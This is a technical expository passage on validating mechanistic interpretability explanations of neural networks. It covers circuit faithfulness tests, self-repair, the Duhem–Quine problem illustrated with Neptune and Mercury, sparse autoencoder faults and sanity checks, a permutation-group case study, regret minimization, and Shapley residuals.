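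- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get a reference, the researcher adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing connections from those.

Two circuits that had been built into small transformers by hand behaved as the tests required. The four that researchers had discovered in trained networks did less well:

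| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python parameter | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient's name | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much, so a circuit that is always worse by a trivial amount fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. A failure of independence may mean that the circuit omits part of the mechanism, but it could also arise if both scores depend on something else, such as how common the names in a prompt are. Passing is also weak evidence, because Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often the two tests miss a real fault.

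The minimality failures are easier to understand. About half of the connections in the circuit for years could be removed without changing its faithfulness, as could about a fifth of those in the circuit for names. So both circuits contained unnecessary parts, and they apparently lacked necessary ones too.

The measured damage also depends on the ablation method. For both of these circuits, replacing every part of the network with its value from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's parts, but this did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Mixing internal values from two prompts may be more disruptive than taking them all from one, so damage after removing a circuit is not by itself good evidence that the circuit does the task.

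### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one part of a network, later parts often change their output in a way that restores some of the lost performance. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, and it is also known as self-repair.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the score. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 when A is ablated:

| Ablated | Score |
| --- | --- |
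| Neither | 3 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Ablating one head at a time suggests that A contributes 1 and B contributes nothing. If a proposed circuit contains A but not B, patching random subsets of the components outside it always leaves A working, so B will look irrelevant however many samples the researcher takes, and the test will give a reassuringly low bound.

The independence test may go wrong in the opposite direction. When the researcher ablates the circuit, B takes over and the rest of the network scores 2 out of 3. The circuit then seems to omit a major part of the mechanism, although B contributes nothing when the network runs normally.

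The right verdict depends on the claim. In the example, it is true that A produces this behaviour on these prompts, even though B has a dormant ability to produce it too. But it would be false to claim that removing A removes the behaviour, and a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about B.

If the circuit omits both heads, patching random subsets can reveal the backup. When each head is included independently with probability $p$, the estimated effects are $1 + 2p$ for A and $2p$ for B. B's estimated effect is therefore only 0.02 at $p = 0.01$, but 1 at $p = 0.5$. Kramár and colleagues describe this dependence on $p$ as a bias because they want to know what happens when a single part is patched. It is useful for finding hidden backups, though, and it is easy to repeat the test with larger subsets.

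Another check is to compare a part's total effect with its direct effect, which is the change in the output when all later parts keep their original values. In the example, A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two effects for three neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. It was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, and this check can't find parts like it that act only through other parts.

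Self-repair may also have affected the study of verb agreement. Ablating the errors in a few neighbouring layers did only moderate harm, and before layer 10 faithfulness usually stayed above 0.8. Ablating them in eight layers at once did much more harm, and faithfulness fell to about 0.3 for layers 11 to 18. The errors at different layers may compensate for one another, so that removing a few has little effect. Alternatively, removing the errors at each layer may do a little damage that accumulates. The first explanation would be favoured if ablating the errors in all eight layers together did much more harm than the sum of the harms from ablating them one layer at a time.

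## Working out which part of the explanation is at fault

A structured residual that affects the network's output shows that the explanation needs changing, but not which part. Astronomers faced this problem with two planets in the nineteenth century.

By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position calculated from Newton's theory. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravity might fail at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within a degree of the calculated position.

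In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving slightly too fast, by an amount that later measurements put at 43 arcseconds per century. He tried the same repair and proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding enough of it. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's law with general relativity, in which the closest point of an orbit advances by an extra

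$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-\epsilon^2)}$$

per revolution, where $M$ is the Sun's mass and $a$ and $\epsilon$ give the orbit's size and shape. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 revolutions per century bring it to 43.

So the explanation of Uranus's orbit was incomplete, and the explanation of Mercury's was wrong. The residuals alone could not show this, since both sets were smooth and far larger than the measurement error. Astronomers could tell the cases apart by testing what each repair predicted about something else. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent in the inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 would also account for Mercury's residuals. But the same exponent would move the Moon's closest point to Earth by about 140 arcseconds per century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled that out.

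### The Duhem–Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it beyond physics in 1951. A hypothesis $H$ predicts an observation $O$ only with the help of other assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_n$. If the prediction fails, logic gives only

$$\neg O \;\Rightarrow\; \neg H \,\vee\, \neg A_1 \,\vee \dots \vee\, \neg A_n$$

At least one member of the bundle is false, but it could be any of them.

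For an SAE, $H$ might be that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. The other assumptions are that the dictionary contains the right directions, that the encoder finds the right coefficients, that training has finished, and that the measure and the reference are suitable. In the dispute over GPT-2's SAE errors, the problem was eventually attributed mostly to the reference.

Someone who wants to keep $H$ can therefore always blame something else. This isn't necessarily bad practice, since Le Verrier did it with Uranus and was right. But it means that a researcher needs evidence on which the candidate faults disagree. If $A$ and $B$ are two rival faults and $E$ is a new observation, Bayes' rule gives

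$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

An observation that is equally likely under two possible faults doesn't change their relative odds. The linear predictability of SAE errors is close to such an observation, because missing features, shrunken coefficients and even pure noise would each produce some of it.

### Faults in a dictionary and how to separate them

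The table lists six candidate faults in an SAE, all of which can be present at once.

| Fault | Pattern in the residual | Separating experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few features | Large errors on particular, usually rare, content | Widen the dictionary or train a new one on the residual, then check that the new features have no counterpart in the old dictionary |
| Shrunken coefficients | Errors along the features that are already active, all in the direction of "too weak" | Keep the same active features and refit their coefficients by least squares |
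| Weak encoder | Errors along directions that the dictionary contains but left inactive | Keep the dictionary and search for the best combination on each input |
| Dense components | Errors on nearly every input, often in the same few directions | Exempt a few directions from the sparsity limit |
| Curved or multidimensional features | Errors that vary smoothly with some quantity and repeat from one feature to the next | Replace sets of single directions with blocks of two or more dimensions |
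| Computation spread over layers | Errors at one layer that features at other layers predict | Train one dictionary on several layers together |

The first three experiments work best in sequence. Suppose an activation is $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3 + d_4$, where the $d_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The dictionary contains the first three and allows up to four active features, but the encoder activates only $d_1$ and $d_2$, with coefficients of 2.5 and 1.5. The squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.5$. Refitting the two coefficients lowers it to 2, searching the whole dictionary lowers it to 1, and adding $d_4$ lowers it to 0. Shrinkage accounts for 0.5 of the error, the encoder's failure to activate $d_3$ for 1, and the missing feature for 1. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so refitting a coefficient can also remove some of the error caused by a missing feature, and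 the split depends on the order of the steps.

Encoders are suspect on theoretical grounds. Shi and colleagues cite a result that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them, whereas a search needs only a roughly linear width. For 60 active features, and ignoring constants, the quadratic figure is 3,600, about the width of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so it lies somewhere between the two cases. But when Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma Scope's encoder with a search, the total error fell only slightly. Encoding and shrinkage together therefore seem to be minor faults in those SAEs, at least for a fixed number of active features. The search couldn't activate more features than the original encoder did, so the result is little evidence about features that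 the limit kept out.

Widening the dictionary is like adding a planet. Earlier research cited by Engels and colleagues found that SAEs learn features for things such as chemical elements and cities in an order that depends on how often they occur in the text. If missing features are the main fault, the largest errors should therefore involve rare concepts. A drop in error after widening the dictionary isn't enough to confirm that missing features are the main fault, though. Bart Bussmann and colleagues found in 2024 that larger SAEs add some features that smaller ones lacked entirely and others that are finer versions of existing ones. The finer versions also lower the error, even though they don't fill a gap.

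Widening also helps when the dictionary has the wrong form. Suppose a network stores a continuous quantity, such as the time of day, as a point on a circle, and the dictionary covers the circle with $k$ evenly spaced directions, of which one can be active at a time. The reconstruction is best at each direction and worst halfway between neighbours. Averaging over the circle gives

$$\text{FVU} = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/k)}{2\pi/k}\right)$$

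This is 6.5% for 7 directions, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28, so each doubling divides the error by about four. The error would keep falling as the dictionary widened, but you couldn't tell from it that all those features describe one quantity. You could tell by plotting the residual against the angle, because the part along the circle forms a sawtooth with one tooth per feature. If the dictionary could activate two features at once, four directions would reproduce the circle exactly and leave no residual to plot.

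Such features exist. Engels and colleagues mention circular representations that an earlier paper found in Mistral and Llama models, as well as small recurrent networks with features that don't lie in any linear subspace. Nobody seems to have measured how much of ordinary SAEs' error these features cause.

The clearest dense component is PC1, which Delisle and Tan's bypass exempts from the SAE. Engels and colleagues suggest generalizing this with a small set of directions that can be active on every input. This would not help if the dense part filled the whole space, as noise would. But the hard-to-predict part of the SAE error is not just noise, because when Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

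Their attempt to predict the error at layer 20 from earlier components also tests for computation spread over layers. Each component predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50%, but that figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting that reconstruction. The earlier experiment that ablated error nodes and restored later features also gave some evidence of this fault, though several other faults could explain the same result.

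The results of changing the architecture are harder to interpret than those of the other experiments, because a new design usually changes several things at once. For instance, the new SAEs of Poduval and colleagues could also use more features than the ordinary ones. A fair comparison needs the same number of active features in both designs and, ideally, a version of the old design with the same extra resources.

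### A mechanism that researchers revised twice

Three teams have explained how small networks learn to combine permutations, and each later team found gaps in the earlier accounts. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. Applying permutation $b$ and then $a$ gives another permutation, $ab$. The permutations form a group under this rule. Each network receives $a$ and $b$, passes them through one hidden layer, and scores every possible answer. Its neurons apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

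*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that the network uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every permutation $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, the neurons multiply them, and the score for an answer $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

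The evidence looked strong. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the scores correlated with the traces for two representations, at 0.509 for the one-dimensional "sign" representation and 0.767 for the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Because the two traces are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the scores can be added, and together the traces explained 84.8% of the variance of the scores. Removing the rest of the variance left the loss unchanged. Inside the network, 12% of the variance of the neurons assigned to the standard representation lay outside the directions the account predicted. Ablating that residual did no harm either, and Chughtai and colleagues suggested it was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU.

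Their account treated the multiplication as a black box. It also did not explain why networks learned the standard representation much more often than "standard-sign", another four-dimensional representation that performs better for the same total size of the weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks of the same design and found that the inputs to most neurons take only a few distinct values. A typical neuron checks a single fact about the answer, such as whether $ab$ moves the item in position 1 to position 5. Permutation $b$ moves that item to some position $m$, and $a$ fills position 5 from some position $m'$, so the fact is true exactly when $m = m'$. The neuron computes

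$$\max(0,\; v_{m'} - v_m)$$

where the five values $v$ might be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the fact is true, the two inputs cancel and the neuron stays silent. Twenty-five facts of this kind are enough to identify any permutation. The permutations that share a value of $m$ form what mathematicians call a coset, which gives the account its name.

No neuron multiplies matrices in this account, but the earlier evidence still mostly fits it, because any function that depends only on $m$ is a combination of a constant and the entries of the standard matrices.

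The coset account also predicts roughly how large the leftover variance should be. With the evenly spaced values above, the variance of the neuron's output splits as follows:

| Part of the neuron's output | Calculated for a coset neuron | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depends on $a$ alone | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Depends on $b$ alone | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Depends on $ab$ alone | 11.8% | 11.3% |
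| Remainder | 10.6% | 12.1% |

Different spacings of the five values would give different shares, so the match may be this close partly by luck. Still, the residual seems to have contained information about how the neurons work, even though the ablation correctly showed that the residual isn't necessary for the output.

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on 128 networks, the most telling of which replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. A coset neuron with a ReLU outputs zero in half of the cases where $m$ and $m'$ differ, so a zero is ambiguous. The absolute value removes that ambiguity. By the same calculation as in the table, the share of the output that depends on $ab$ alone would rise from 12% to 44%. The networks' mean loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of one permutation's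 input lowered accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that this account was also incomplete. Many choices of the values $v$ make the inputs cancel at the right time, and some would give a network that performs badly. The account also left out exactly how the neurons' outputs combine into scores and what the bias terms do.

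They found that each $v_m$ is the projection of a vector $w_m$ onto a direction $u$ that all neurons in the circuit share. The representation's matrices permute the vectors $w_m$. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of these vectors. The standard representation has five, evenly spaced in four dimensions, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. For standard-sign the smallest such set has ten vectors, so a circuit needs 100 neurons, and the main network in the first study had only 128. This accounts for the preference that Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain.

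Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts by turning them into proofs:

1. A program uses the account to build an idealized version of the network.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized version.
3. It finds an upper bound on how far the real scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin exceeds that bound. On those inputs, the residual can't change the answer.

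The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Across 100 trained networks, running every input took 2.2 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy, 100%. The minimum from the new account averaged 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds to compute, while the minimum from the coset account was 0% for every network.

The 50.4% is an average over two groups of networks, with a guarantee close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the others. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the direction $u$ varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors had no neuron. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. The two earlier descriptions of individual neurons fitted all of the networks, so they could not distinguish the two groups.

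The 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the program assumes the worst case for everything an account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. But they also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe and got results in the same direction, so the interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed.

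In Duhem's terms, the matrix multiplication was the faulty step in the first account, whose description of the scores still holds as an approximation. The coset account was closer to the case of Uranus, because later work added to it without overturning it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained part of the pattern by proving that training drives each neuron to a single representation with probability one, though the network it studies squares its inputs where the others apply a ReLU.

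### Scientific regret minimization

In the permutation case, people found the faults by inspecting the weights. Psychologists have a more systematic method, which uses a second, more accurate model to decide which residuals to examine. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed it for large sets of human decisions.

Let $f$ be the true function, $y = f + \varepsilon$ the data with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $g$ the interpretable model that needs repair. The raw residual $y - g$ has an expected square of

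$$\mathbb{E}(y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

When there are many cases, the largest raw residuals are mostly noise. The researcher therefore trains a black-box model $\hat f$ on the same data and examines $\hat f - g$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big] + \mathbb{E}(\hat f-f)^2$$

If the black box's errors are unrelated to those of $g$, the middle term is zero, and the new residuals are a better guide whenever the black box's squared error is below $\sigma^2$.

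Agrawal and colleagues state the more general condition that the last two terms together are smaller than $\sigma^2$. That isn't sufficient, because if the black box made exactly the same mistakes as $g$, the condition would hold, but every residual would be zero and would not reveal the fault.

They applied the method to 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. Their starting model added up a value for each character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5% and a neural network predicted 16.8%. The share was between 11 and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas, so the data for this one were probably wrong.

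In the dilemmas where the model and the neural network differed most, people saved humans crossing illegally rather than animals crossing legally, while the model often predicted the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals and repeated the process. After four rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the neural network's.

Repairs found in this way can fit quirks of one data set, so the researchers tested three of them in new experiments with predictions registered in advance. One repair made criminals an exception to the new rule. In the experiment testing it, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals less often than other people in all 18 comparisons. The other two experiments confirmed seven of eight predicted effects and eleven of twelve predictions of no effect.

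The method normally needs a large data set for each task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* avoids this by using Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on many psychology experiments, as the black box. People in the study chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The initial explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, and in all of them people had followed a better expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the rule with a weighted average of counting positive ratings and following the best expert.

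The Akaike information criterion (AIC) combines misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. The repair lowered the explanation's AIC from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, then gave the repair step to another language model, which received the code of the current explanation and the cases that explanation missed. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best explanation reached 71.7.

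When an explanation uses only a partial description of the input, as "this feature responds to French" does, a flexible predictor given the same description can estimate how well any such explanation could do. If the predictor beats the current explanation, the explanation makes poor use of the description. Otherwise, the description needs more detail. This test is less useful for an explanation of a neural network's full behaviour, which can be compared with the network directly because the network has no noise.

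### Shapley residuals

Some explanations have a form that no refitting can repair. A common way to explain a model's prediction is to divide it among the input features with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all sets it could join:

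$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. But they describe the model as a sum of separate contributions, which is the wrong form if features interact.

The network in the earlier example computes $x_1 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$, with independent inputs that average zero. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ its output is 3.2. Knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 2 if $x_2$ is unknown and by 3.2 if $x_2$ is known, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average, 2.6. Knowing $x_2$ raises it by 0 if $x_1$ is unknown and by 1.2 if $x_1$ is known, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.6. The function $1.3x_1 + 0.3x_2$ has the same two Shapley values at that point, although its inputs don't interact.

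*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures what this averaging discards. It treats calculating Shapley values as a projection onto additive explanations, and the residual is the part that the projection removes. With two features, the residual is proportional to the difference between a feature's two contributions, so it is zero for the additive function and nonzero for the network. Kumar and colleagues intend the residual as a warning against reading too much into the Shapley values. As a possible repair, *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes grouping interacting features and giving them a joint score.

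The blame can again fall on the wrong part, because the residual depends on how $v$ handles unknown features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) works through the function $x_1 + x_2 + kx_1x_2$ when the inputs have correlation $\alpha$ and the known feature helps to predict the unknown one. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the residual is proportional to

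$$\tfrac{k}{2} - \big(1+\tfrac{k}{2}\big)\alpha$$

If $k = 0$, the function is additive, but any correlation still produces a residual. If $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the residual is zero at that point despite a strong interaction.

Exact Shapley residuals are also expensive, since the number of sets doubles with every feature. A text of 50 tokens has about $10^{15}$ sets but only 1,225 pairs. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, therefore measured pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. With $v$ as the vector of outputs and $N$ as the full set of tokens, their score for tokens $A$ and $B$ is

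$$\frac{\big\|v(N) - v(N\setminus A) - v(N\setminus B) + v(N\setminus\{A,B\})\big\|}{\|v(N)\|}$$

Nearby tokens interacted most. In BERT, tokens in the same idiom interacted more than other pairs at the same distance, as we would expect if the meaning of an idiom isn't the sum of the meanings of its words. In GPT-2, this was true mainly for tokens that were farther apart.

The same numerator can be applied to the parts of a circuit. In the earlier self-repair example, the score was 3 with both heads working, 2 without head A, 3 without head B and 0 without either. The Shapley values are 2 for A and 1 for B, although B does nothing while A is working. The interaction is $3 - 2 - 3 + 0 = -2$, which is negative because each head matters more when the other is missing.

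## Explanations that pass the tests and are still wrong

The methods for locating faults all need a residual that is large or has a pattern, but a false explanation can leave a small residual with no pattern. The network may use a different mechanism from the one described and still give the same outputs on every test input. The mapping between explanation and network may be flexible enough to fit almost any hypothesis. An error term may force the explanation's outputs to match the network's. The measure may give high scores to dictionaries that have learned little.

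### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Quicksort and mergesort are two ways of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one element, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list, so if a network used one and the explanation described the other, the residual in the output would be zero on every input.

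*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses this pair to show a limit of causal scrubbing. The test can confirm that part of a network sorts lists, but it can confirm the sorting method only if the hypothesis also names the intermediate steps. Even the outputs may match only on the inputs tested. For example, "greater than 3" and "at least 4" give the same answers for whole numbers but differ at 3.5. An interpretation is therefore "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

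Naming the intermediate steps makes a hypothesis easier to refute, but may still not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They searched in two directions:

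- They listed the subnetworks that compute XOR correctly by themselves and found 85. For each one, they counted the ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. The average was 536, which makes about 45,500 explanations.
- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values are swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

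Each of these explanations has zero residual by its own criterion, yet most are incompatible with one another. In statistical terms, the mechanism is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine a unique answer. Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow them to one.

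XOR has only four inputs, which do little to constrain an explanation. A language model's behaviour on millions of texts constrains it much more, although the model also has far more parts. Training the small networks on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

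They point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. That is fair for predictions close to the tested inputs, but explanations that agree there can disagree elsewhere.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of the problem, which need different remedies. If the data fit several explanations, the researcher can allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network really has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as with the backup heads in self-repair, the researcher needs more targeted interventions.

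### Mappings that can fit almost anything

Researchers often test claims about intermediate steps with a method called causal abstraction. They write the hypothesis as an algorithm with an internal variable. For the Mary and John task, this could be whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They then train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a hidden vector $h$ into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. To test the map, they take those coordinates from a source input and the others from a base input, then convert the result back:

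$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{variable}},\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The network continues from $h'$. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task passes this test with perfect accuracy on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always give different hidden vectors, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden vector, so $\phi$ can identify the input and send every swapped combination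 to some vector that produces the required answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues trained maps that did well on held-out examples. On the task with two names, the maps reached 100% accuracy for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible enough map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

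This suggests allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supported that restriction by noting that nobody then knew of a causal variable that a pretrained language model encodes nonlinearly. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to show that linear maps can also produce false matches.

Suppose we add a neuron to a model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't influence anything. If the neuron is 3 for a woman and −3 for a man, and a second coordinate controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and positive values giving "are", then "the man next to the counter" is $(-3,-1)$ and "the woman next to the counter" is $(3,-1)$.

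A linear map can project onto the diagonal direction between the two axes. Copying the coordinate along that direction from the woman's sentence into the man's moves the hidden state by $(3,3)$ to $(0,2)$. The model then outputs "are", so gender seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

We can refute this particular claim by running the model unaltered, because it still writes "is" after "the woman". A false mechanism that predicted ordinary outputs correctly would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in trained language models too, using linear maps on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

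In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found an SAE feature in Pythia-70M that reliably made the model choose plural verbs when they raised it at the last word of a prompt. But in unaltered runs on sentences like "The man that the dogs see", the feature followed the number of the noun inside the clause ("dogs"), not that of the main subject. The feature could control the verb, but the model wasn't using it to do so. They therefore also required a feature to take clearly different values for singular and plural subjects in unaltered runs.

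### Matches that hold by construction

A polynomial of degree ten passes through all eleven points of Anscombe's set I and so leaves no residuals, but a straight line with some scatter describes those data much better. The polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points, so it would have fitted any other eleven values equally well.

A polynomial with enough terms can fit a set of data points exactly, though an extra point would probably show that it's wrong. Error nodes give a replacement model the same freedom, so it would match the network exactly even if its dictionary were made of random directions. Testing it on new prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because researchers recalculate the errors for each prompt.

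### Dictionaries that score well without learning much

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for neural networks, which is to run the whole method on a system known to lack the mechanism and see whether it still finds one.

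*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. It compares ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and training only adjusts when the SAE uses them.
- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature stays random, and training adjusts the threshold and the direction.
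- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

These are results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
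| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing replaces the features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country but keeps other facts, such as the language spoken there. In a separate test of whether a language model could describe the features accurately, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

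The paper's headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each measure. No single control matched the SAE on every measure, but each score alone would have been weak evidence that training had found real features.

The paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. One type recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

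Uneven feature frequencies explain much of this. In the distribution the paper used, the most common 8% of features contribute about 55% of the variance, so a dictionary can do well on average without finding most of the others.

An SAE with a lower error can even have worse features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. With 13 active features per input, the SAEs had a squared error of 0.00031 and recovered 11% of the true features. With four, the error was 34 times as large, but the SAEs recovered all 22. This makes sense because eight independent directions are enough to build any vector in eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use 13 at once can reach a low error without finding the true features.

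Finding the right direction isn't enough either. Bal ablated the 22 features that matched a true direction in a poorly trained SAE, and 17 had no effect because they never became active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22.

### Untrained networks and repeated training runs

Another control trains an ordinary SAE on an untrained network. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on the same model with its initial random weights. The SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in both models, mostly 80 to 90% for the trained one.

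An untrained network still receives real text, in which words and phrases recur, so its activations have regularities that a dictionary can find. Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate that an SAE with 32 active features could explain at most 6.35% of the variance of normally distributed noise in 512 dimensions. That limit is too low, since keeping the 32 largest coordinates of each vector would explain about 32%, but the SAEs explained far more of the variance in the network's activations than either figure, so those activations aren't just noise. A high share of explained variance can therefore come from the statistics of the text, and doesn't show that the SAE has found anything the network learned.

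A researcher can also train the SAE twice from different random starts and check whether the same features appear. This is a separate test from reconstruction, which settles much earlier than the features do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tracked one SAE that explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, 82% after 10%, and 86% at the end. At the 10% mark, many feature directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their random initial directions.

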